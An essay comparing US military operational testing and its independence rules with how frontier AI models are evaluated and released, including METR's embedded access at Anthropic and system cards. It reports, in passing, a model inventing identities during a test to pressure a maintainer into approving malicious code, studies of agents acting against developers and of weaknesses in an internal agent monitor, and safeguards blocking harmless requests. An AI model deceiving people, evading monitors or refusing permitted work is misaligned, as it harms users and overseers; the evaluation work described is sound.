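# Military operational testing as a model for releasing frontier AI

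## What operational testing is and how AI models are released

An operational test is a trial of a system by its intended users, in conditions close to real use, to find out whether it does its job. Armed forces test aircraft, rifles, radios and software this way before buying them in quantity, and the US Congress requires such tests for major weapons. GAO, Congress's audit agency, has called operational testing the primary means, short of war, of predicting how a weapon will perform in combat.

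The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, follow a looser process than the military's. They test a model before release and often let a small group use it before opening it to everyone. In both fields, someone has to decide whether to put a complicated new system into wide use before anyone has seen how it behaves under those conditions.

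### Two kinds of test

Military testers distinguish operational tests from developmental tests, which are run by or for the developer to check whether a system meets its technical specification. Suppose, for example, that a contractor has written a program that shows the staff of a brigade headquarters where friendly and enemy units are. The contract requires every position report to reach every screen within two seconds, with 300 people logged in. For the developmental test, engineers simulate 300 users on a good network and find that the reports arrive in one second, so the program passes.

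For the operational test, a real brigade staff takes the program into the field for a week. They work in shifts, from tents, over radios that an opposing team is jamming. They have only the training and manuals that every later brigade will get. Each time the link drops, the program logs everyone out, and logging in again takes six minutes. By the third day the staff has gone back to a paper map. The specification didn't cover logging in under jamming, so the engineers had no reason to measure it.

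Something similar happened in the 1990s to the Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), the Army had made more than 50 design changes since the missile's first operational test and considered technical tests enough to show that it was still fit for combat. The Pentagon's test office (the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E) insisted on another operational test before full production. It also required soldiers to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them, a step that a technical test has no obvious reason to include. Missiles that the soldiers had carried failed to leave the launch tube because a wiring harness on an external restraining pin was badly designed, and the Army redesigned the part.

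Developmental and operational testing are less separate than they were. The Department of Defense's governing instruction, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), allows testers to count developmental test data towards operational conclusions if the data meet agreed criteria, but still requires dedicated operational tests. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the acting director went further and proposed greatly reducing, or even ending, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Closer integration is attractive because faults cost less to fix when testers find them early. But in 1997 GAO's auditors listed it among the trends that could weaken the test office's independence.

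### Three verdicts and a judgement on the test

Operational testers report three main verdicts. A system is *effective* if it accomplishes its mission. The Department of Defense judges this for "the unit equipped with the system", so a program that works perfectly is not effective if the brigade using it loses track of the enemy. A system is *suitable* if its people can use it and keep it working, which depends on reliability, maintenance, training, safety and the quality of the manuals. It is *survivable* if it and its users can withstand an attack, including a cyberattack, and then resume the mission. For weapons, testers also judge lethality, the harm the weapon does to its target.

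A system can do well on one count and badly on another. In 1993 the test office found the Army's M1A2 tank unsuitable because the turret moved without a command, hot surfaces burned people and a machine gun fired by accident. A tank with these faults can still hit its targets. The Army's own testers had called the tank suitable. The turret problem came back in a further test in 1995, and testers found the tank safe only after more design changes.

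The test office also judges *test adequacy*, which is whether a test was good enough to support a verdict. If hostile hackers had a single afternoon with the brigade's software and found no way in, the tester has learned little about whether it is survivable. The test office and the Air Force disagreed about adequacy in the case of Joint STARS, an aircraft whose radar tracks vehicles on the ground. After its deployment to Bosnia, the Air Force's testers gave a favourable assessment. The test office concluded that the aircraft had met one of three critical requirements for effectiveness, with limitations, and that nobody could yet tell whether it met the other two. It also objected to the phrase "nothing significant to report" for periods when hills had blocked the radar and the crew could see nothing.

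### From prototype to full production

In a standard American programme, a contractor builds the system and a government programme manager is responsible for its cost, schedule and performance. Each armed service has a service test agency outside the programme manager's authority, which runs operational tests and reports to the head of the service. The test office covers the programmes on its oversight list, which includes the largest ones and any others the director adds. It approves their test plans, analyses the data and reports to the Secretary of Defense (now styled the Secretary of War) and to Congress, but does not usually run tests itself. A senior official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether a programme moves from one phase to the next.

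*Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's university for purchasing staff, outlines a plan covering three milestones. A working group of testers, engineers and users writes the plan for the programme manager before testing starts. The plan links each test to the decision it will inform and lists the money, ranges and targets the testers will need. The test office approves the section on operational testing for programmes on its list.

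Milestone A begins the prototype phase. Contractors build early versions, and the service test agency can already use design documents and early data to warn of operational risks. After Milestone B, the contractor completes the design while government testers and the contractor's engineers run developmental tests. The service test agency observes these tests and may give pre-production versions to trained units for an interim assessment.

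Milestone C begins low-rate initial production, in which the factory makes a limited number of units, often about a tenth of the planned purchase. Some are used in the initial operational test, which the service test agency runs with ordinary military users, realistic threats and all the other equipment the system depends on. The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they would have in a real deployment. The service test agency then reports its results, the test office analyses the same data independently, and the decision authority rules on whether to start full-rate production. For a major programme, full-rate production cannot lawfully begin until the test office's report has gone to the Secretary and Congress. Later, follow-on tests check repairs, modifications and performance against new threats.

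Programmes can depart from this order. In early fielding, commanders give a system to users for real operations before operational testing is complete. A waiver is a formal decision by a named authority to skip or replace a required test. The middle tier of acquisition is a fast purchasing route for prototypes and rapid fielding, with fewer required steps than the standard one. Programmes on this route hold an operational demonstration, which does not have to be as thorough as an initial operational test unless the system is about to enter regular service.

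### Why Congress created the test office

During the Vietnam War, American troops found that their new M16 rifles jammed in combat. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reproduces a Marine's account of fights in which as many as half the rifles failed. The Pentagon at first blamed the problem only on poor cleaning. TIME's *Defense*, a news report from the period, recorded the Pentagon's reversal and traced the jamming to the powder in the cartridges. A House subcommittee investigated in 1967, and the Army then set up its own review. The Army's review panel had to consider, among other things, whether the Army's test procedures were adequate to detect such problems (*Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel*, 1968).

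Reform took another fifteen years. According to the National Academies, a 1971 law required the Pentagon to report operational test results, and the deputy secretary told each service to put such tests under a command independent of the system's developers. Those commands became the service test agencies. But the department's top official for operational testing still worked for the under secretary who developed the weapons. In *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Asman (1983) complained that officials often lowered the performance standard after a weapon tested badly, and quoted a congressional staffer who likened the department to students who grade their own exams and "make them up as well".

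GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), presented to the Senate that June, reported that major weapons were reaching the forces when little or nothing was known about how they actually performed, partly because testers were short of aerial targets and equipment to simulate enemy electronic warfare. Senator William Roth gave the hearing a broader explanation, which Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019) reprints. He said a weapon project "creates a momentum of its own" because the contractor wants to reach production and officials have their reputations at stake. Roth saw many benefits in the wish for speed, so long as somebody independent checked what the weapon could do.

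Roth, David Pryor and Nancy Kassebaum led the Senate effort to create the test office. According to POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015), the Senate approved their amendment 91 to 5. It became law that September. POGO links the law to the M16 and to the failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In its 1997 account, GAO emphasizes conflicts of interest among the officials who both bought weapons and oversaw their testing. GAO's explanation fits the design of the office better, because its director is appointed by the president, confirmed by the Senate, and outside the chain of command that develops weapons.

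Congress added live-fire testing in 1986. In a live-fire test, testers shoot real munitions at a vehicle or aircraft carrying its normal combat load of fuel and ammunition. The immediate cause was the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle. GAO auditors found that the Army had tested it under conditions that made it look less vulnerable. GAO's *Concerns About the Army's Vulnerability Testing* cites the official who monitored the tests as saying that the Army avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas. The Army kept buying Bradleys in the meantime, and the auditors estimated that it would have bought 5,000 of its planned 6,882 by the time live-fire tests ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

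The services were slow to act on the new law. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, a committee review of aircraft programmes some years later, found that the Navy and Air Force had neither planned live-fire tests of complete, loaded aircraft nor requested waivers. But the committee also saw clear signs that designers were considering vulnerability early, and it credited the law with a good effect even where no complete aircraft had undergone live-fire testing. A later statute moved live-fire testing under the test office, which still oversees both operational and live-fire testing, but with less than half the staff it had before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts of May 2025.

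### How a frontier AI model reaches the public

No American law sets a sequence of phases for AI models comparable to Milestones A to C, but as of late 2026 the leading developers follow broadly the same order, with many variations.

A developer first trains a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, so that it predicts text and other data well. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, use software tools and decline certain requests. Engineers measure successive versions during this process. Once a version is good enough, the company's staff begin to use it for their own programming and research, sometimes well before outsiders know that it exists. These employees use the model for real work, but a service test agency would not accept them as typical users because they work for the developer and are unusually expert.

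The next step is pre-release evaluation, which tests a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before a given stage of release. Evaluators ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users or cheats on tasks. They also try to get past its refusals and the filters around it. The developer does most of this work, but outside bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also examine some models, generally with whatever time and access the developer grants. Many evaluations rely on published questions, which may be in the model's training data. An independent test dataset avoids this problem because the developer has never seen it and the testers keep it private.

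The company may then open the model to a restricted group, such as chosen customers or security specialists who can use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. It then releases the model to the public, usually through an app and a paid interface for other companies' software. Some developers instead publish the weights, and cannot recall the copies afterward. After release, the company continues to retrain the model, change its standing instructions, adjust the filters or connect new tools, often under the same product name.

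Staged release means making a model available to successively larger groups, with a decision between stages. OpenAI popularised the term in 2019, when it released four sizes of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, from smallest to largest. Companies now more often vary who gets access than the size of the model. In most cases, the company's own executives make the decision at each stage, under a safety policy the company wrote.

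Pre-release evaluation resembles developmental testing more than operational testing, because specialists run it on tasks they have set up. Restricted access is closer to an operational test, because outside users do their own work with the model. But companies seldom say beforehand what result would stop the next stage, and no body like the test office judges whether the trial was adequate.

The comparison also has limits that better organisation would not remove. Military testers mostly check whether a system does what its users need. AI evaluators must also check whether a model would do what a malicious user wants, and a trial with typical users provides little evidence about that. In this case, greater capability is a worse result. Low-rate production gives the Pentagon time to test before full production, because factories build slowly and the government can withhold the larger order.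 A finished AI model needs no factory, although computing capacity limits how many people can use it at once, and no single customer can halt its release by refusing to buy it. A general-purpose model also has no written mission against which testers could judge its effectiveness.

The question is which military practices would improve the release of AI models, and which work only because a government is buying a defined system for a known purpose from a supplier it can refuse to pay.

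## Who tests, and what keeps the testers independent

Two sections of title 10 of the US Code, the body of law on the armed forces, contain most of the rules that keep American weapons testers independent. Section 139 creates the test office, and section 4171 governs operational tests of major programmes. The 2024 Department of Defense instruction adds the procedures. The rules deal separately with the director's job, the test plan, the money, the data, the contractor and the report, because interference with any one of them can spoil a test, as when a programme manager withholds data from a director whose job is secure.

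### The director's job

Section 139, whose text appears in CustomsMobile's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the president to choose a director from civilian life, without regard to political affiliation and "solely on the basis of fitness" for the job. The president may dismiss the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. A president could therefore lawfully dismiss a director over an awkward test report, but would find it hard to do so quietly.

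These protections have gaps. An acting director does not need the Senate's consent, and an acting director issued the test office's latest annual report. The law also requires that the director have enough staff and funding, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, an online guide to the code. But the law sets no minimum, so it gave the office little protection when the defense secretary cut more than half its staff.

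Section 139 also bars the director from taking part in developmental testing, except to give advice. A director who had helped guide a system's development would later be judging partly their own work. The acting director's proposal to merge developmental and operational testing would have to comply with this rule unless Congress changed it.

### The plan, the money and the data

The programme manager sets up the working group that drafts the test plan. But if the programme is on the oversight list, no operational test can begin until the director has approved the plan and the resources for it. The plan must arrive at least 30 days beforehand, which gives the test office time to object.

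The director's control continues during the test. Testers who cannot carry out the whole plan need the director's agreement to change it, and a test with missing data counts as incomplete unless the director waives the requirement. In the earlier example, when the brigade staff went back to a paper map on the third day, the programme manager could not then switch off the jamming, test for four more days and report a complete trial.

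The funding arrangement is the weakest of these protections. Section 4171 makes each programme pay for its own operational tests, so a manager who has overspent on development can save money by testing less. But having to pay for a second test also gives the programme a reason to fix known faults before the first. The manager cannot set the test budget alone, because the director approves the resources along with the plan and, for major programmes, decides how many units to buy for testing, as PolicyRisk notes. Still, the director can only refuse an inadequate plan, and if the programme has already spent its test money, a refusal delays the test without funding it.

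The rules on data are firmer. Section 139 entitles the director to see the services' records and test data, including information about models and simulations, and to have observers at their tests. Under the department's instruction, people with the right clearance and a need to know must get prompt access even to classified and proprietary datasets. A contractor's trade secrets limit who may see the data but do not justify withholding it from the tester. For AI-enabled systems, the programme manager must also appoint a trusted agent to help identify the datasets that independent testers will use.

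### The contractor and the report

The rule limits the contractor's employees to the roles they would have in deployment. A company mechanic who would service the aircraft at a forward base can service it during the test, but a software engineer who would stay in California can't sit behind the operator and suggest which button to press.

Section 4171 also generally bars a company that helped develop or build a system from advising the test office on testing it, or from helping to set the criteria for collecting data and judging performance. This matters because the same few engineering and consulting firms work for many parts of the Pentagon. The director can waive the ban on advice, but only by stating in writing that enough has been done to keep the adviser impartial, and the department's inspector general reviews each waiver. In frontier AI, the company that trains a model usually also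 writes the tests and decides which scores would be worrying.

After a test, the director can report to the secretary without approval from the officials who buy weapons. For programmes on the oversight list, the services and the official who will decide on production also receive the director's report. The secretary may add comments to a report to Congress, but section 139 gives the secretary no power to rewrite it. Congress can receive the classified report while the public gets an unclassified version or none. The Pentagon has recently removed test reports from public view.

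### Why there are two sets of testers

Each service test agency is independent of the programme manager but reports to the head of a service that may have wanted the weapon for a decade. The agency's commander will probably depend on the same service for their next promotion. A borderline result can therefore become a pass without anyone giving an improper order.

The safeguard is a second opinion from the test office, which sometimes disagrees with the service's own testers. It judged the M1A2 tank and the Joint STARS aircraft more harshly than they did. These cases show that testers can draw different conclusions from the same trial, and that those who report to the service can draw the more favorable one. GAO chose the cases to illustrate what the office contributes, so we can't tell from them how often a service's testers are too lenient.

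This second opinion still depends on measurements that the services take. A smaller programme that is not on the oversight list gets only the service's verdict.

### The government AI institutes

In AI, the nearest equivalents to the test office are the UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Taxpayers fund both. Their funding is arguably more independent than that of a weapons test, because the developer doesn't control the budget.

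They are much weaker on access. Both have relied on voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework with government access up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could offer three days and still be within the framework. Unlike the Pentagon's director, neither institute can refuse to let a test begin until the developer has supplied adequate time and data.

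The institutes can publish, and in late 2024 they issued joint reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But they know that a developer who dislikes a report may give them less access next time. They also belong to governments that want a successful AI industry. When the Commerce Department renamed the American institute CAISI in 2025, it also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI is a little like a service test agency, which works for an organisation with an interest in the result.

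No second body oversees the institutes the way the test office oversees the service test agencies. This became awkward when one of the British institute's own tests went wrong. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) mentions Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude Mythos 5 model had invented identities during the test to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm, and it may well be right, but it was reporting on its own test.

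### METR's terms

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has had deeper access inside AI companies than any other evaluator whose terms are public. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the developers, though they give it free access and tokens, the units companies use to meter model use.

METR's access has varied from one project to the next. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a one-month pilot on the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. Except where the report says otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In another project, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has repaired the ones they found that affected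 the working system. METR has not verified the repairs, whereas the military can verify repairs with a follow-on test.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with outside evaluators (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees now have desks and equipment in the company's offices and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

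Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too close to the company, has too few people and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of an incident at OpenAI was married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said that the appointment came after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field is small and that people who have worked at the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

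METR's record is some evidence against the charge of closeness. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic risk report and said it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. A captured evaluator would be very unlikely to publish that. But the review does not address Gyges's point about authority, because Anthropic could have ended the relationship the next day, which a bank cannot do with its examiner.

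### The November 2026 assessment

A few months later METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may move faster than outsiders can follow. METR's staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

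Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or by three. On the main measure, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the speed-up and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

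With a range this wide, a reader would want to see what else persuaded the team, but much of that evidence is missing. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that Anthropic's researchers face. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. This protects readers, who would not know where the gaps are if the company had edited the text silently.

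Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds and because rival developers could use the missing details to speed up their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The second reason has merit. If the danger is that AI research is accelerating, publishing the techniques behind the acceleration could make it worse. The Pentagon has the same difficulty with the weak points of its aircraft, and it sends the full report to members of Congress who may read classified information. No law requires that any legislature or regulator receive METR's unredacted text.

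Hiding the evidence also does more harm in AI than it would in weapons testing. A tester who calls a radio ineffective is applying requirements written beforehand, so the verdict alone carries some information. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the study of how AI might escape human control has no settled methods, and that companies don't make standard claims that an outsider could simply verify. In such a young field, other researchers need the evidence to work out what a good test would be, and they can't learn much from an evaluator's opinion, however honest.

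Anthropic also controlled part of the inquiry. It could decline individual requests, although METR said the access it got exceeded its expectations. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. This is the clearest difference from the Pentagon's rules, under which a programme cannot drop part of an approved test without the director's agreement. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but METR could not insist on the check.

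METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. An American government employee negotiating for a job with a contractor would ordinarily have to withdraw from any matter affecting the contractor's finances. METR also disclosed that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

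The assessment was thorough, but it was not an operational test. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, and under Section 4171 a study based only on documents or simulations does not count as operational testing. This is not a criticism of METR, which was measuring the pace of a company's research and could hardly have field-tested that. But the assessment should not be taken as evidence of how any particular model behaves in ordinary use.

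Even so, METR's access revealed something no outsider could have found. Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator who sees both versions of a report can tell the public when the public version is misleading, if the company allows it.

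### What a contract could fix and what needs a law

The table compares the protections one by one.

| Protection | Test office | Service test agency | UK and US AI institutes | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the tester's job | President and Senate; Congress must hear the reasons for a dismissal | The armed service | The government of the day | METR, but Anthropic can end its access |
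| Who pays | Public funds for the office; the programme for the test | The service for the agency; the programme for the test | Taxpayers | Donors; Anthropic supplies free tokens |
| Who controls the plan | The director approves it and any change | The agency, subject to the director for listed programmes | The institute, within the access the developer agrees to | METR chooses its methods; Anthropic can decline requests |
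| Right to data | In law | In department rules | By voluntary agreement | By agreement with Anthropic |
| Developer's influence on the tester | Legal limits on contractors' staff and advisers | The same limits on contractors' staff in tests | Civil service conflict rules | METR's own conflict policy |
| Who gets the full report | The secretary and Congress | The service; the test office analyses the same data | The government | METR and Anthropic; the public gets a redacted version |

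A better contract could close several of these gaps. It could list the planned checks at the start and let the company drop one only if the evaluator consents or the company publishes its reason. It could refer disputes over redaction to a neutral person both sides trust. It could also guarantee that the evaluator can return to test whether fixes have worked.

More than a hundred researchers and other specialists signed an open letter in September 2026 that goes some way towards such terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to give evaluators the access of highly privileged employees, direct contact with the board and protection from retaliation. It would permit redactions only for a limited time and for particular purposes, including the protection of intellectual property, which might well have covered much of what Anthropic removed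 in November. If so, the letter's terms would still have allowed Anthropic to withhold that evidence for a time. Contact with the board would have helped sooner, because directors could have read the full findings while they were still current.

A contract binds a company only if the company agrees to sign it. The Pentagon can refuse to buy a tank, but METR buys nothing from AI companies, so it can withhold only a favorable opinion. Henry Papadatos, director of the nonprofit SaferAI, made a similar point to Curi about the companies' voluntary disclosures, which he said are "only based on their goodwill". Only a law could give evaluators access that a company cannot revoke, or require that a legislature receive unredacted findings. Anthropic has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

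According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Developers can decline a visit from METR, but those covered by the law will not be able to decline an audit. But a developer that releases several models a year will release some of them between audits. Section 4171 instead ties the test office's report to the decision on full production. If Illinois's auditors depend on developers for their fees, they will also have a reason to please them that the Pentagon's test director does not have.

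## How an operational test is designed and judged

An operational test starts with a decision that somebody has to make. For the map program that a brigade staff gave up for paper, an official must decide whether to send it to every brigade in the Army. Before choosing what to measure, the testers need to know what that official has to learn. Under the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), planners draw up a chart that links each decision to the relevant measures, and each measure to the tests or simulations that will supply the data. Readers can use the chart to spot unnecessary measurements and any decision that still lacks a planned source of data.

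### From the mission to a plan

Testers next break the mission into tasks. The Navy's test agency, OPTEVFOR, calls its version of this mission-based test design. According to its *Test Planning Handbook* (2024), it aims for conditions "as close as possible" to those its sailors will meet in combat. For the brigade staff, the tasks are to know where its own units are, notice when the enemy moves and get orders out in time. A measure for the second task might be the share of enemy sightings that reach the commander's map within five minutes. Unlike the contract's two-second limit, which applied only to the program, this measure covers everything between the scout and the commander, including the radio, the software and tired soldiers on the night shift.

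Suitability needs its own measures. Some are mechanical, such as the hours between failures. The department also asks for measures of workload, ease of use and users' trust in the system. A staff that distrusts the map will go back to paper, while one that trusts it too much may fire on a position the program has put in the wrong place.

Then the planners choose the conditions. Suppose they expect jamming, darkness and a moving headquarters to affect the program. With two settings for each, there are eight combinations. Starting with a fixed headquarters in daylight without jamming and changing one condition at a time would take only four runs, but it wouldn't show what happens when the staff moves at night under jamming, which may be when the program fails. A statistical method called design of experiments helps planners pick combinations that reveal such interactions without trying everything,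 and DOT&E still presses military programmes to use it. Planners calculate the number of runs separately. For the threats, they rely on intelligence about what an enemy is likely to have during the system's whole service life, so the test may need to include a jammer that doesn't exist yet.

Before they have any results, the testers put all this in a plan, along with the test's known limitations and how they expect each one to affect the conclusions. This prevents anyone from choosing limitations afterwards to explain away a bad result or from playing down a gap in the testing behind a good one.

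The test office approved 87 test plans in fiscal 2025 and refused one, along with one master plan. In both cases the programme lacked the resources to check that its simulations matched reality. The office's staff see drafts well before the final version, so the low number of refusals doesn't by itself show that the office is lenient. The office also often approves a plan on conditions, for example that the testers try every intended capability or cover arctic and tropical climates.

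### In the field

Before the test begins, a readiness review covers earlier results, safety certificates and unresolved technical risks. If the engineers already know that the program logs everyone out when the link drops, they should fix it first, because a brigade's week in the field is too expensive a way to confirm a known fault.

The brigade gets the version the Army plans to field. For software, the Department of Defense counts the manuals, training and helpdesk as part of that version. Soldiers who have taken the normal training course operate the program, and the people who would defend its network in wartime also do so during the test.

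A red team, a group that plays the enemy, attacks the system. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) provides for both cooperative tests, such as penetration tests, and adversarial ones. In a cooperative test, specialists work with the people who run the system to find many weaknesses quickly. In an adversarial test, they attack while the brigade is trying to do its job. If the red team steals a password, the testers record the theft and watch whether the defenders notice, whether the commander loses the map and how long the staff takes to get it back. The department describes what they are judging as the ability to prevent, mitigate and recover from an attack.

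The Navy's test directors may have to plan the simulated enemy's moves themselves. OPTEVFOR's *Test Execution Handbook* (2023) lists "Red Force" tactician among a director's roles.

After the test, the testers score the data, which means deciding which records count and how to classify them. If the map froze for ten minutes because a soldier tripped over a cable the testers had laid for their own instruments, the failure should not count against the program, but it should if the soldier pressed the wrong button because two buttons look alike. The department requires a formal process with criteria for these decisions. It also requires testers to re-examine older data after a software change, since a reliability figure from March may not apply to the June version. Once a group has authenticated the data, nobody may alter them.

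The testers also survey the users, which DOT&E says is often the only way to find out about workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys must be designed as carefully as any other instrument. The service test agency and the test office then write separate verdicts.

### Why the verdict covers the users, and why adequacy is separate

A contractor whose system does badly may well complain that the soldiers made mistakes. Sometimes this is fair, but if soldiers with the normal training keep making the same mistake, the next brigade will make it too. Testers therefore judge the unit together with its equipment. In DOT&E's words, "Hardware and software alone cannot accomplish missions." This approach also leaves open who should fix the problem. A new log-in screen, a better manual or two more days of training might each solve it, and the cheapest fix may not involve the code.

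The disadvantage is that a poor system can pass because the unit using it is excellent, or a good one can fail because the unit is bad. A comparison group doing the same work without the new system would help to separate the system's effect from the unit's, but it would make the test more expensive.

Testers need to judge whether a test was adequate separately from whether the system passed, because a short, easy test finds fewer faults. If they reported only whether the system had passed, a programme manager could improve its chances by testing less. But a serious fault found in an inadequate test is still a fault, so such a test can provide better evidence that a system is flawed than that it works.

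### The results for fiscal 2025

In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4, close to the pattern of the previous nine years. Some tests used a different version of the system from the one in the field. Other tests produced too little data, relied on poor simulations or took place on ranges that could not reproduce realistic conditions. Safety rules restricted some tests, and some networks were off limits to the red team.

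The table shows how many systems earned each full verdict. The totals are below 26 because some reports did not cover every question and others, often on systems in early use, came before there was enough data.

| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

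A single year covers too few systems to show a trend. If two more systems had been rated effective, the 2025 rate would have been slightly above the earlier one. Of the seven systems that fell short on effectiveness, DOT&E called four partly effective.

The nine-year record is more informative. Fewer than half of the systems were judged suitable, even though engineers had usually tested them for years before the full operational test. This gives some indication of how much a developer's own testing can miss, although developers probably knew about some of the faults already. The record isn't a fair sample of all military purchases, because the oversight list favours large and complicated programmes.

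The systems that fell short on effectiveness in 2025 could not carry out one of their main missions, broke down too often, or did badly in certain conditions against the threats and targets they were meant for. Those that fell short on suitability had problems with hardware and software reliability, safety and training. Poor survivability was mainly due to cyberattack. Across its reports, DOT&E also keeps finding immature software, unreliable network connections, equipment that is hard to use and inadequate manuals. Most of these are ordinary problems that a developer's engineers seldom run into, because they know the product and work on a good network.

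### A system card as a test report

AI developers following the same method would state the use they were releasing a model for and have ordinary users try it with the safeguards the public will get. They would also have a live adversary attack it, and publish a section on what the tests could not show. The system card, the report that a developer publishes on a new model's tests, is the document to compare with this method.

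Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which refuses certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. The company has since replaced both with version 5.2, which follows the same pattern (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

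Fable's stated use is "general use", which gives a tester nothing to measure. Mythos's is more specific, because organisations apply for it for defensive security or biomedical research. But Anthropic arranges its cards mainly by danger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the November card chapter by chapter, under headings that include biological threats, cyber, safeguards and agentic safety (the behaviour of a model that acts on its own). Anthropic's most definite verdicts are on harmful uses. It judged that the September model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to devise a new one.

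*Real users.* In its November announcement, Anthropic says its engineers used the model before release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. These accounts are good evidence that the model can be useful, but they come from the company's own staff and don't measure how often the model succeeds.

Anthropic ran its main risk evaluations and its standard safety tests on Mythos, which is sensible for finding out how dangerous the model could be if its safeguards failed. The results tell the public less about the product they will use, because the safeguards change it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards came into play in under 5 per cent of sessions, and that questions on some topics went to a different, less capable model. An operational tester would count that substitution as part of the system and would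 want to know how it affected the work of, for example, a biology teacher. The September card acknowledges in general terms that Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5 did at launch.

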